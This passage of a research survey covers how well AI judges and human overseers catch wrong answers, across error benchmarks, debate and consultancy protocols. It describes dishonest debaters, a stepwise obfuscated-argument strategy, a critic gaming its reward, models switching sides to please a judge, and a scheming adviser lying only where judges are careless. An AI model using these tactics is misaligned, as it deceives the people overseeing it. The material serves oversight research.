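The resulting benchmark, ReaLMistake, has 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. About 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama 2's contain an error. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours on the labels, and a second person verified each one. The researchers tested 12 models as judges. The detection rates below are for a GPT-4 version released some months after the one that wrote the responses, and for human experts on a small sample.

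| Task | GPT-4 judging Llama 2's errors | GPT-4 judging GPT-4's errors | Experts judging GPT-4's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing mathematics problems | 86.9% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| Checking claims against evidence | 54.8% | 11.9% | 95.5% |
| Deciding whether a question is answerable | 62.1% | 12.6% | 86.4% |

The gap between the first two columns may mean that GPT-4 was particularly bad at noticing errors like its own. Another explanation is that Llama 2 was a weaker model and made cruder mistakes, but Claude 3 Opus caught a smaller share of Llama 2's errors than of GPT-4's on two of the three tasks.

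Some weaker judges had higher detection rates because they flagged most responses as wrong. Llama 2 70B caught 83% of GPT-4's errors in the claim-checking task, but only 62% of the responses it flagged were wrong. Since 63% of all the responses were wrong, it did no better than flagging responses at random. Kamoi and colleagues also read a sample of the judges' explanations and found that open models often gave wrong reasoning even when their verdict was right.

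Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) chose control over realism in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. For their benchmark, FBI, GPT-4-Turbo wrote answers and then altered each in one specified way, such as replacing a name, breaking a calculation or dropping an important fact. Graduate students reviewed every alteration. The benchmark contains 1,884 answers with defects in 22 categories and 516 with harmless changes. Each defective answer has an almost identical counterpart without the defect, which a natural error usually lacks. If a judge gives the two the same score, the experimenter knows that the defect had no effect on the score.

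One of the alterations changes only the answer reported at the end of the solution. For the pens question, the altered solution might read: "12 pens make four sets of three. Each set costs $2, and 4 × $2 = $8. The answer is $10." The benchmark has 97 answers altered this way. The number GPT-4-Turbo missed depended on how the researchers asked it to judge them.

| Method of judging | What counts as a miss | Missed, out of 97 |
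|---|---|---|
| Score only | The score is no lower than for the original | 43 (44%) |
| Explanation, then a score | The same | 43 (44%) |
| Explanation and score, with a grading rubric | The same | 48 (49%) |
| Choice between the original and altered answers | The judge does not choose the original in both orders | 39 (40%) |
| Score, with the original answer as a reference | The altered answer gets full marks | 1 (1%) |

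In 32 of the 39 misses in the direct comparison, the verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Giving the judge a reference answer nearly eliminates misses, partly because only full marks then count as a miss, which is a narrower definition, but mainly because the judge can compare the answer with the reference instead of checking the solution. This result therefore shows little about checkability.

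In 16 of the 43 cases where the judge wrote an explanation and did not lower the score, another model found that the explanation reported a mistake. Scores alone cannot distinguish these cases from ones where the judge missed the error.

Miss rates were very different for other types of error. When GPT-4-Turbo gave only a score, it missed 28 of 149 broken calculations (19%), less than half its miss rate for altered final answers. It missed 89 of 100 spelling errors, although some graders would reasonably decide that a misspelling does not deserve a lower score. Doddapaneni and colleagues report that judges missed more than half of the defects on average, but this average depends heavily on the mix of categories. The researchers chose that mix, and nothing in their method makes it match the errors that models produce.

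When Llama 3 70B had a reference answer, it was strict with nearly everything. It gave full marks to no more than 5% of the defective answers in any of the four broad groups, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless variants, so the first figure alone would overstate how well it detected errors.

The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current judges. *Hard2Verify* (2025), by Pandit, Xu and colleagues, is a more recent benchmark of natural errors in the long solutions of stronger models. People spent more than 500 hours labelling individual steps in frontier models' answers to recent, open-ended mathematics problems, which shows how much work it takes to keep a set of natural errors up to date. The researchers tested 29 verifiers and found that, with a few exceptions, open models did worse than closed ones.

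### Traces left by insertion

The bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted for CriticGPT were harder for people to catch than the natural ones. Planted errors can also be too easy to catch, because an edited passage may not fit the text around it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), by Teo, Yamada and colleagues, tests for this problem in a benchmark for systems that review scientific papers.

The researchers had a model map the claims, evidence and methods in each of 257 papers from AI conferences. They used these maps to choose passages at different distances from a main claim, and replaced each passage with one that contradicts the original. This produced 1,164 altered copies, each containing one contradiction. They introduced the maps because their early attempts, which started from random sentences, mixed contradictions of central claims with changes to minor details.

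They then asked people to read 50 of the contradictions. The raters judged that 34% did not cohere with the neighbouring sentences and that 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. With only 50 passages, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 22% to 48% for the first figure. Even so, a check for machine-sounding prose would have missed most of the incoherent passages, because sentences can each read naturally without fitting together.

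Better wording also cannot hide a planted contradiction, because the editor changes one passage and the rest of the paper still supports the original claim. A reviewer can find the error by comparing the two parts, without knowing which is true. An author who sincerely believes a false lemma will probably write a paper consistent with it throughout, so finding that error requires checking the mathematics. The planted error in the pens example avoids inconsistency by carrying the wrong number through all the later steps, but this is much harder to do in a whole paper.

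Teo and colleagues also tested their review system on real errors, using papers withdrawn with a comment explaining what was wrong. The system found the stated error in 16% of these papers, or 26% when the researchers also accepted a similar criticism. By comparison, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions of main claims, counting a success if any of four reviews found the error.

At least part of this difference has causes other than traces of editing. The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, but the researchers had designed the system for machine-learning papers. The 70% covers only the most central contradictions, and detection fell for those further from a main claim. The withdrawal comments were also often vague. One mentions only a flaw in Lemma 9, and under the stricter standard the automatic grader gave no credit to a review that had questioned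 that lemma.

Teo and colleagues point out that if inserting errors makes them easier to notice, a poor score on the benchmark is more worrying. The next-best review system caught only about a quarter as many contradictions of main claims as theirs did. A system that misses easy errors will probably miss harder ones too, but a high score may come partly from noticing traces of the insertion. Comparing detection rates for the incoherent passages and the rest would give some idea of how much these traces help.

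Wrong solutions can contain telltale traces even if no one has edited them. For example, if researchers train one model to write correct solutions and another to write wrong ones, a judge might learn to tell the two apart by style.

### Seeded faults in software testing

Software engineers have asked for decades whether artificial faults can stand in for real ones. To evaluate a set of tests, they make small automatic changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and count how many of the changed versions, called mutants, the tests catch. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults in five open-source programs. For 73% of the real faults, tests that exposed the fault also caught more mutants than tests that missed it. Mutants are therefore useful for comparing sets of tests,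 although the other 27% of real faults showed no such link. The result applies only partly to judges of AI outputs. Traces of editing can help a person or model reading the code, but they cannot help a software test, which runs the program and compares the result with the expected one.

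## Debates in which one side must defend the wrong answer

Unlike a natural error or a planted bug, a wrong answer in a debate has an advocate who can respond to the judge's doubts, choose which evidence to show and attack the case for the right answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one. To test this, most experimenters assign one debater the wrong answer.

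### Two answers and a story the judge has not read

The standard design uses QuALITY, the reading-comprehension benchmark that Wen and colleagues also used to study training on human approval. Debate researchers take its science-fiction stories, which average about 28,000 characters, and keep only the questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story but that every reader without a time limit got right. From each question's four options, they keep the correct answer and the wrong answer that careful readers most often named as the best distractor.

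One debater defends each answer. Both can read the story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Judges can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge, because the stories are fiction. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges gave initial probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

This design gives every question a wrong answer that a debater defends, even when a model would get the question right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a model judge that could read the story chose correctly 92.5% of the time. At that rate, a model answering 400 such questions would make about 30 natural errors, probably on the most confusing questions. Assigning a debater to defend the wrong answer to each question yields 400 wrong answers,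 so the experimenter can compare judges or formats on the same questions.

The usual baseline is consultancy, in which an adviser defends the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Accuracy means different things in the two formats. In a debate, a judge who makes a mistake always accepts the wrong answer, so accuracy equals the detection rate. In consultancy, accuracy is the average of the detection rate for wrong answers and the acceptance rate for correct ones, so a judge who believes every adviser has an accuracy of 50% and a detection rate of zero.

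### From no benefit to a large one

The earliest experiments on QuALITY found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew the stories write one argument for each answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments by professional writers. The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their side, and a larger one if that side was wrong.

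These judges could look at the story, but had at most five minutes for each judgment. The researchers recruited 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. In one condition the judges saw the story and the excerpts the writers had selected, and in the other they also saw the arguments. They could abstain if unsure. With a weak incentive to abstain, judges who had read both rounds of arguments chose the wrong answer 20.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% for judges without arguments. A stronger incentive lowered the rates to 13.3% and 13.7%. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

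Both groups saw the excerpts, so the study measured only what the arguments added to evidence the writers had already selected. The excerpts did improve accuracy in the single-turn study.

Michael and colleagues took the story away from the judge and let the debate run for as long as the judge wanted. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software confirmed as verbatim. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and then chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

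log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge extended the debate. A judge who stops at once with even odds scores −1. The logarithm makes honest probabilities the best policy, and the penalty discourages the judge from dragging out the debate until the debaters have quoted the whole story.

Judges reached 84% accuracy in human debates and 74% in human consultancies (p = 0.04). Khan and colleagues then found a similar gap with model debaters, for both human and model judges.

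| Advisers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Question and answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Michael and colleagues) | Humans | 84% | 74% | – |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Humans | 78% | 80% | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 samples (Khan and colleagues) | Humans | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 samples (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

An opponent helped to expose wrong answers more than the ten-point gap in the first row suggests. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges detected 60% of wrong answers in consultancy, against 84% in debate. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges must have accepted about 88% of correct answers in consultancy, about four points more than in debate.

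Michael and colleagues added consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time, so the two conditions were not perfectly matched. They collected 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, with about 25 wrong verdicts in each group.

### What greater persuasiveness did

Khan and colleagues varied how strongly the debaters' arguments were optimized to persuade the judge. In best-of-N sampling, a debater model writes N candidate arguments and a second model, which has not seen the story, picks the one it rates most likely to persuade the judge. The wrong answers are therefore both assigned and optimized. The researchers made 20 debaters from four models by varying N and by having some revise their arguments after criticism, then entered them in a tournament.

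More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. These results are limited to model judges because the human judges saw only arguments selected from 16 samples.

The improvement in debate does not mean that persuasive lies are easier to catch. Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones, on the Elo scale familiar from chess. If the honest debater has rating C and the dishonest one W, the judge picks the correct answer with probability

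1 / (1 + 10^((W − C)/400)).

Suppose the honest debater starts 100 points above the dishonest one, which gives the judge an accuracy of 64%. Selection then adds 150 points to the honest debater's rating and 50 to the dishonest debater's, so the gap grows to 200 points and accuracy rises to 76%. But the dishonest debater has also become more persuasive. If it faced the original honest debater, the gap would be only 50 points and accuracy would fall to 57%. Debate benefited from selection because selection improved the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

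In consultancy, where there is no opponent to improve, selection increased consultants' persuasiveness more when they defended wrong answers than when they defended correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, leaving more room to improve at the latter. If so, a model's first argument for a wrong answer is a weak test of a judge. Selecting from a few extra samples gives a harder test without further training.

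### Why judges could catch these answers

One reason is the use of verified quotations. Khan and colleagues ran debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. Model judges were least accurate when they had only arguments, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more freely. They were most accurate when they had only quotations, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest side. This fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that adding arguments to excerpts did not help judges. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not detect it.

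Someone also has to choose the right quotations. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the dishonest side faces an opponent who has read the story and wants to bring out that evidence. Even so, in 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side.

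The design also guarantees that one debater defends the right answer. Outside an experiment, nobody knows which answer is right, and two copies of a model may share the same mistaken belief, so a critic has to find any error itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested such critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with debaters who chose their own positions. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding a critic to consultancy cut the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10 points. It didn't help in the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that an opponent's value depends on what it knows that the judge doesn't.

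A third reason is that the models were bad at lying. When GPT-4 was the consultant, Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one. Its lies were clumsy enough for judges to notice, and they kept some doubts even when it was honest. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when they had the wrong answer. The researchers rewrote the prompts to reduce this, and using the most plausible distractor also helped.

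An assigned wrong answer can therefore be easier to catch than a natural error. A model that has misread the story will argue for its mistake as fluently as for anything else, and has no reason to concede. Assigning a model the wrong answer gives it a reason to deceive but doesn't necessarily make it good at deceiving. Human debaters are better at it, and the detection rate in consultancy was 60% with humans, compared with 87% with GPT-4.

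### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In QuALITY, the honest debater can usually defeat the wrong answer by finding the right passage. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe what they call the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot say where the error is. They encountered it in experiments where people debated physics questions.

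The proposed debates are recursive. One debater supports an answer with a few subclaims, the debaters pick one subclaim to dispute, and the first debater supports it with smaller ones. This continues until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The judge has to read only one path through the argument.

A dishonest debater can exploit this procedure as follows.

1. Start with the wrong answer and choose a related subclaim. It should be probably true if the answer were right, and about 50% likely to be true given that the answer is wrong.
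2. Make sure that the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would support the answer if it were true.
3. Assert the subclaim, argue that it implies the answer, and repeat the process for the subclaim itself.
4. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false but plausible assumptions to support almost anything.

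The dishonest debater need not know which subclaims are false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong and that at least one step must therefore be wrong, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being faulty. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one flaw, checking 100 steps at random finds the flaw 1% of the time.

The judge cannot reject every argument of this kind, since some correct arguments are as long and depend on as many steps. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument also contains a hidden flaw. In both cases, one side says that a step is certainly true and the other says that it is very probably true. In a partly worked-out honest argument that Barnes and Christiano examined, the two sides' probabilities for individual claims differed by at most about four percentage points. To favour the honest side, the judge would often have needed to be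 at least 99% confident of a claim.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two primes so large that nobody has been able to find them. The honest debater says that the number has smaller factors, because a reliable test shows it is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could use that ability to factor the number.

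Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would work. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is far harder than checking a proof about the test, so failure to find an error is weaker evidence for the dishonest argument than for the honest one. They found no such difference to point to in the physics debates, and believed they could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

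A debater can't always write out every step of an argument for a checker to go through. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version a person could check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or if it fails only when many steps are wrong.

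The QuALITY results provide little evidence about this threat. Khan and colleagues limited their transcripts to 900 words, and the debaters could search the whole story for a contradiction. A high detection rate under those conditions shows that judges can use a refutation when an opponent has one.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability but does not have to find the false one. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues in the same way on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge.

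If neither debater can find the flaw, Bob now wins. In the RSA example, he might give each of the two claims a probability of 50%. Alice would have to show whether one of these figures is too high or too low, which she cannot do without knowing something about the factors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a form of soundness in which, for any dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average using not much more computation than the prover. The guarantee covers all provers of a given power, but it holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so it does not rule out failures on individual questions.

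For completeness, the honest prover must be able to divide the claim into subproblems that she can solve, and the resulting argument must be stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Consider an argument with 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be true. If each step has a probability of 99.99%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. If each has a probability of 99.9%, the figure drops to 37%. Bob can therefore defeat the argument by lowering every estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and Alice may be unable to prove any of his lower estimates wrong. An argument with several independent lines of support would survive such small changes.

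The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting wrong ones. Each correct answer needs only one stable argument, but nobody knows how many important questions have one. The proof also treats human judgment of the final, simple claims as the standard of truth, and it applies to players at equilibrium, which real training may not reach. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

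### Debates with current models

Recent experiments have moved from stories hidden from the judge to factual questions on which the judge may already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with existing beliefs about COVID-19 judge claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether the United States had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Neither the judges nor the debaters had a hidden text to consult. The researchers recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. They also required each debater to use reasoning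 that matched its assigned side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise move towards the same position.

Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. In a separate group given consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison is less clear because the debate group started ten points lower, and judges who start below 50% can become more accurate just by growing less sure and guessing. Of the 92 judges in the debate group, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after, and the final score is not clearly better than chance. Even after the debate, these judges accepted the wrong claim 42% of the time, compared with 12% for the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Differences in subject, judges and prior beliefs could contribute to that gap, as could the lack of verified quotations.

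Model judges gave mixed results. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

An opponent can also mislead the judge about correct answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Gemini model learned to write mathematics solutions and to criticize them before a weaker judge. The critic earned more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, and the judge's verdicts then stayed informative for much longer than in training without a critic. The drawback is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

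Separate research has measured how persuasive current models can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with an AI or a human persuader. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

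These experiments do not measure whether people can recognize a wrong answer, because the political positions had no gold label and nobody scored the participants on accuracy. Each conversation also had only one persuader, as in consultancy, so the results do not show what would happen if an equally persuasive opponent replied. They do suggest that the human consultants of 2023 were a weak substitute for a current model. Michael and colleagues' debaters deceived judges 40% of the time, and a model willing to use its full persuasive ability might deceive them more often.

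In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI was held to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Khan and colleagues capped each debater's argument at 150 words, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* capped it at 100. Such caps remove much of what makes a current model persuasive, so the detection rates may not carry over to an assistant with no length limit.

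## Advisers assigned an answer compared with advisers who choose one

In ordinary use, a model chooses its own answer, argues for it and is sometimes mistaken. In the consultancy experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, the experimenters assigned the answer and made it wrong half the time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) tells consultants that it does not matter whether their answer or their arguments are correct, because their only goal is to convince the judge.

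In assigned consultancy, the adviser is told which answer to defend, whereas in open consultancy it defends the answer it prefers, so its wrong answers are natural errors. Open debate adds an opponent. One debater, the protagonist, defends its preferred answer, and the other has to defend the alternative.

### One judge with two accuracies

Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time when it is free to choose, and a judge believes everything it hears. The judge's accuracy is 90% in the open test and 50% in the assigned test. In both tests it detects no wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate is 100%.

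The gap comes from the mix of right and wrong answers. Let a be the share of the adviser's answers that are correct, c the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. Then

accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − f).

An assigned test fixes a at 50%, which gives c and f equal weight. In an open test with a strong adviser, a is close to 100% and f hardly matters. The table compares the trusting judge with one who checks the answers and catches most of the wrong ones but also rejects a few correct ones.

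| | Judge who believes everything | Judge who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 100% | 90% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 30% |
| Accuracy in the open test | 90% | 88% |
| Accuracy in the assigned test | 50% | 80% |

The judge who checks has the lower accuracy in the open test. With this adviser, a judge who rejects one correct answer in ten would have to catch more than nine wrong answers in ten to do better than blind trust. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how often a judge accepts wrong answers, and an open test has to report this false acceptance rate separately.

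### Nine tasks with both designs

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and paired each correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. The adviser was Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only the last could judge questions with images. All of these models are now several generations old.

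| Type of task | Datasets | What the judge lacks | Adviser's free choice is correct | Adviser's own mistakes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY, BoolQ, and GPQA with an article | The article | 88% | 46 |
| Closed | MMLU, GSM8K, PrOntoQA, TruthfulQA, GPQA | Nothing, but most judges are weaker models | 84% | 102 |
| Multimodal | MMMU | Nothing | 71% | 37 |

Kenton and colleagues built the open versions from conversations they had already run. They had run each consultancy twice, with the adviser defending the correct answer once and the wrong answer once. To find the adviser's preferred answer, they asked it the question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which it had defended that answer. The wrong answers in open consultancy are therefore a subset of those in assigned consultancy, and the adviser defended all of them under the same instructions.

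The open debate analysis included every debate and labelled the side that matched the model's own answer as the protagonist. This labelling cannot change the judge's overall accuracy. It only allows debates in which the protagonist was right to be separated from those in which it was wrong.

### Judges missed more of the adviser's own mistakes

When the adviser defended a correct answer, judges were about as accurate in open consultancy as in assigned consultancy. When it defended a wrong answer, they were less accurate in open consultancy, so they caught a smaller share of the natural errors than of the assigned wrong answers. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong, so their acceptance was weak evidence that the answer was correct.

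The size of such a gap depends on how often the adviser is right. Let f₁ be the false acceptance rate on questions that the adviser would get wrong by itself, and f₂ the rate on questions that it would get right. The open test measures f₁, while the assigned test measures

(1 − a)f₁ + af₂.

On the closed tasks, 84% of the assigned wrong answers were on questions that the adviser would have answered correctly. If a judge accepted 80% of the adviser's own mistakes but only 30% of the other wrong answers, the test with assigned answers would give a false acceptance rate of 38%. Using that figure to estimate the rate for natural errors would understate it by more than half.

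Kenton and colleagues suspect that the adviser's own mistakes fall on harder questions, whereas randomly assigned wrong answers fall on easy and hard questions alike. Another possible reason is that a model may argue poorly for an answer it would not have given, as GPT-4 seemed to do in the QuALITY consultancies. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, which used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They recorded which side each of four models took, then had the models act as consultants. The models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for the side they had already taken, whether they chose that side for the consultancy or were assigned it.

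The adviser and the judge may also make the same mistakes. This is clearest on the closed tasks when Gemini 1.5 Pro judges its own arguments, because the adviser's preferred answer is the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gives when asked directly. On every natural error, the judge would therefore probably have chosen the same wrong answer without advice. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have two advisers defend the same wrong answers to the same questions, one that would have chosen those answers and one that would not.

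### What an opponent changed

Judges rejected far more of the model's own mistakes in open debate than in open consultancy, but they also accepted somewhat fewer of its correct answers. As in the QuALITY debates, the opponent of a mistaken protagonist always argued for the right answer. If a question had many possible answers, the opponent might argue for another wrong one.

Some of the differences held across all three types of task. Judges sided with the model's preferred answer at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. They were more accurate in assigned debate than in assigned consultancy.

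Overall accuracy in the open versions was less consistent. On extractive tasks, judges were more accurate in consultancy than in debate, even though they missed more of the adviser's mistakes in consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both formats, while weaker judges were less accurate in debate. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose consultancy for extractive tasks, even though it has the higher false acceptance rate.

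Debate also had mixed results compared with having judges answer without help. When judges could not see the article, debate helped all of them except Gemma 7B. On closed tasks, only GPT-3.5 improved by a statistically significant amount, and Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates on closed tasks in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In 6 of the 12 debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater found a reading that suited its answer.

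### The case for letting the adviser choose

Kenton and colleagues took open consultancy from Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), which urged researchers to use it instead of assigned consultancy as the baseline for debate. Debate can easily look good next to an adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time. A model trained on human feedback is closer to an open consultant, since it chooses its answer and is rewarded if people find the answer convincing.

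Roger's proposal is also a way to train a model. The adviser picks a side, argues for it and earns more reward the more it convinces the judge. After training, users adopt the side it picks. Roger wanted this to work even if the adviser is scheming, meaning it is secretly trying to undermine the people who rely on it.

An adviser trained to be as convincing as possible will pick the correct answer, whatever its other aims, if it knows that its best argument for that answer would be more convincing than its best argument for the wrong one. If the two arguments would be equally convincing, a scheming adviser can pick the wrong answer every time without being any less convincing, whereas random assignment would give the right answer half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the two arguments were equally convincing could toss a coin instead of asking an AI.

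He also argues that an open consultant can sometimes do better than a debate. In one of his models, C and W vary randomly from question to question, with averages of ε and −ε and a much larger standard deviation σ. A judge who picks the more convincing side in a debate is correct with probability Φ(√2 ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 56% if σ is ten times ε. An open consultant that knows the correct answer but cannot predict the random variation does best by always defending the correct answer, because this is more convincing on average, so the answer it picks is always right. The model assumes that hearing both arguments together does not change how convincing either one is, which Roger admits is unrealistic.

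The advantage in this model disappears if the adviser can predict how the judge will react to each argument. It then defends the wrong answer on the 44% of questions where W is greater than C, so its accuracy also falls to 56%. As the adviser understands the judge's weaknesses better, its choice of side reveals less about the truth.

Roger also argues that an assigned adviser has little reason to begin a long calculation that may contradict the answer it must defend, whereas an open consultant can do the calculation first and then defend the result. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with a trained adviser, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues' higher accuracy for open consultancy on extractive tasks is consistent with this prediction, but they did not train the adviser, and they scored the judge's verdicts rather than the adviser's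 picks.

One commenter on Roger's post disputed the assumption that the truth is more convincing when a judge hears only one side. The commenter could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge without expertise might accept whichever one they heard. In a debate, the judge could accept only one of them. Kenton and colleagues found that all five debaters they rated were more persuasive when they had the correct answer. But this was in debates, and even if the truth is more convincing on average, the lie could be more convincing on some questions.

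### Choosing where to deceive

A deceptive model would also choose its answers, and it would choose wrong ones where it expected the judge to accept them. Suppose it answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and lies on the five where it has noticed the judge is careless. If the judge accepts all 100 answers, accuracy is 95% and the false acceptance rate is 100%. A test with assigned answers to the same 100 questions might show the judge catching most wrong answers, because nearly all of them would be on questions where the model would never have tried to lie.

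An open test with an honest adviser does not cover this case either, since its only wrong answers are the adviser's sincere mistakes. But with the assigned design, researchers who report results question by question can see where the judge is vulnerable, including on questions that an honest adviser would get right.

Some evidence suggests that models choose a side to suit the judge. In an earlier part of their experiment, Carro and colleagues asked models which side they wanted to defend before a judge whose described character clashed with the models' own views. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge. These questions have no gold label, so the experiment measured neither accuracy nor detection. It does show that an adviser told to persuade may not defend the answer it would give if asked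 directly. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the model's answer without mentioning a judge, so the natural errors in their study include no strategic choices.

### Later experiments with stronger models

Most later studies have used one design or the other. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* both assigned the consultant's answer. Elasky and colleagues chose the open design because they thought forcing an adviser to defend a false position made consultancy too weak a baseline. One of their advisers was Claude Opus 4.6, with Claude Opus 4.5 as its judge. Without help, the adviser answered 60.5% of the 120 visual puzzles correctly and the judge answered 28.8% correctly, so an open test with this pair would yield about 47 natural errors by the adviser.

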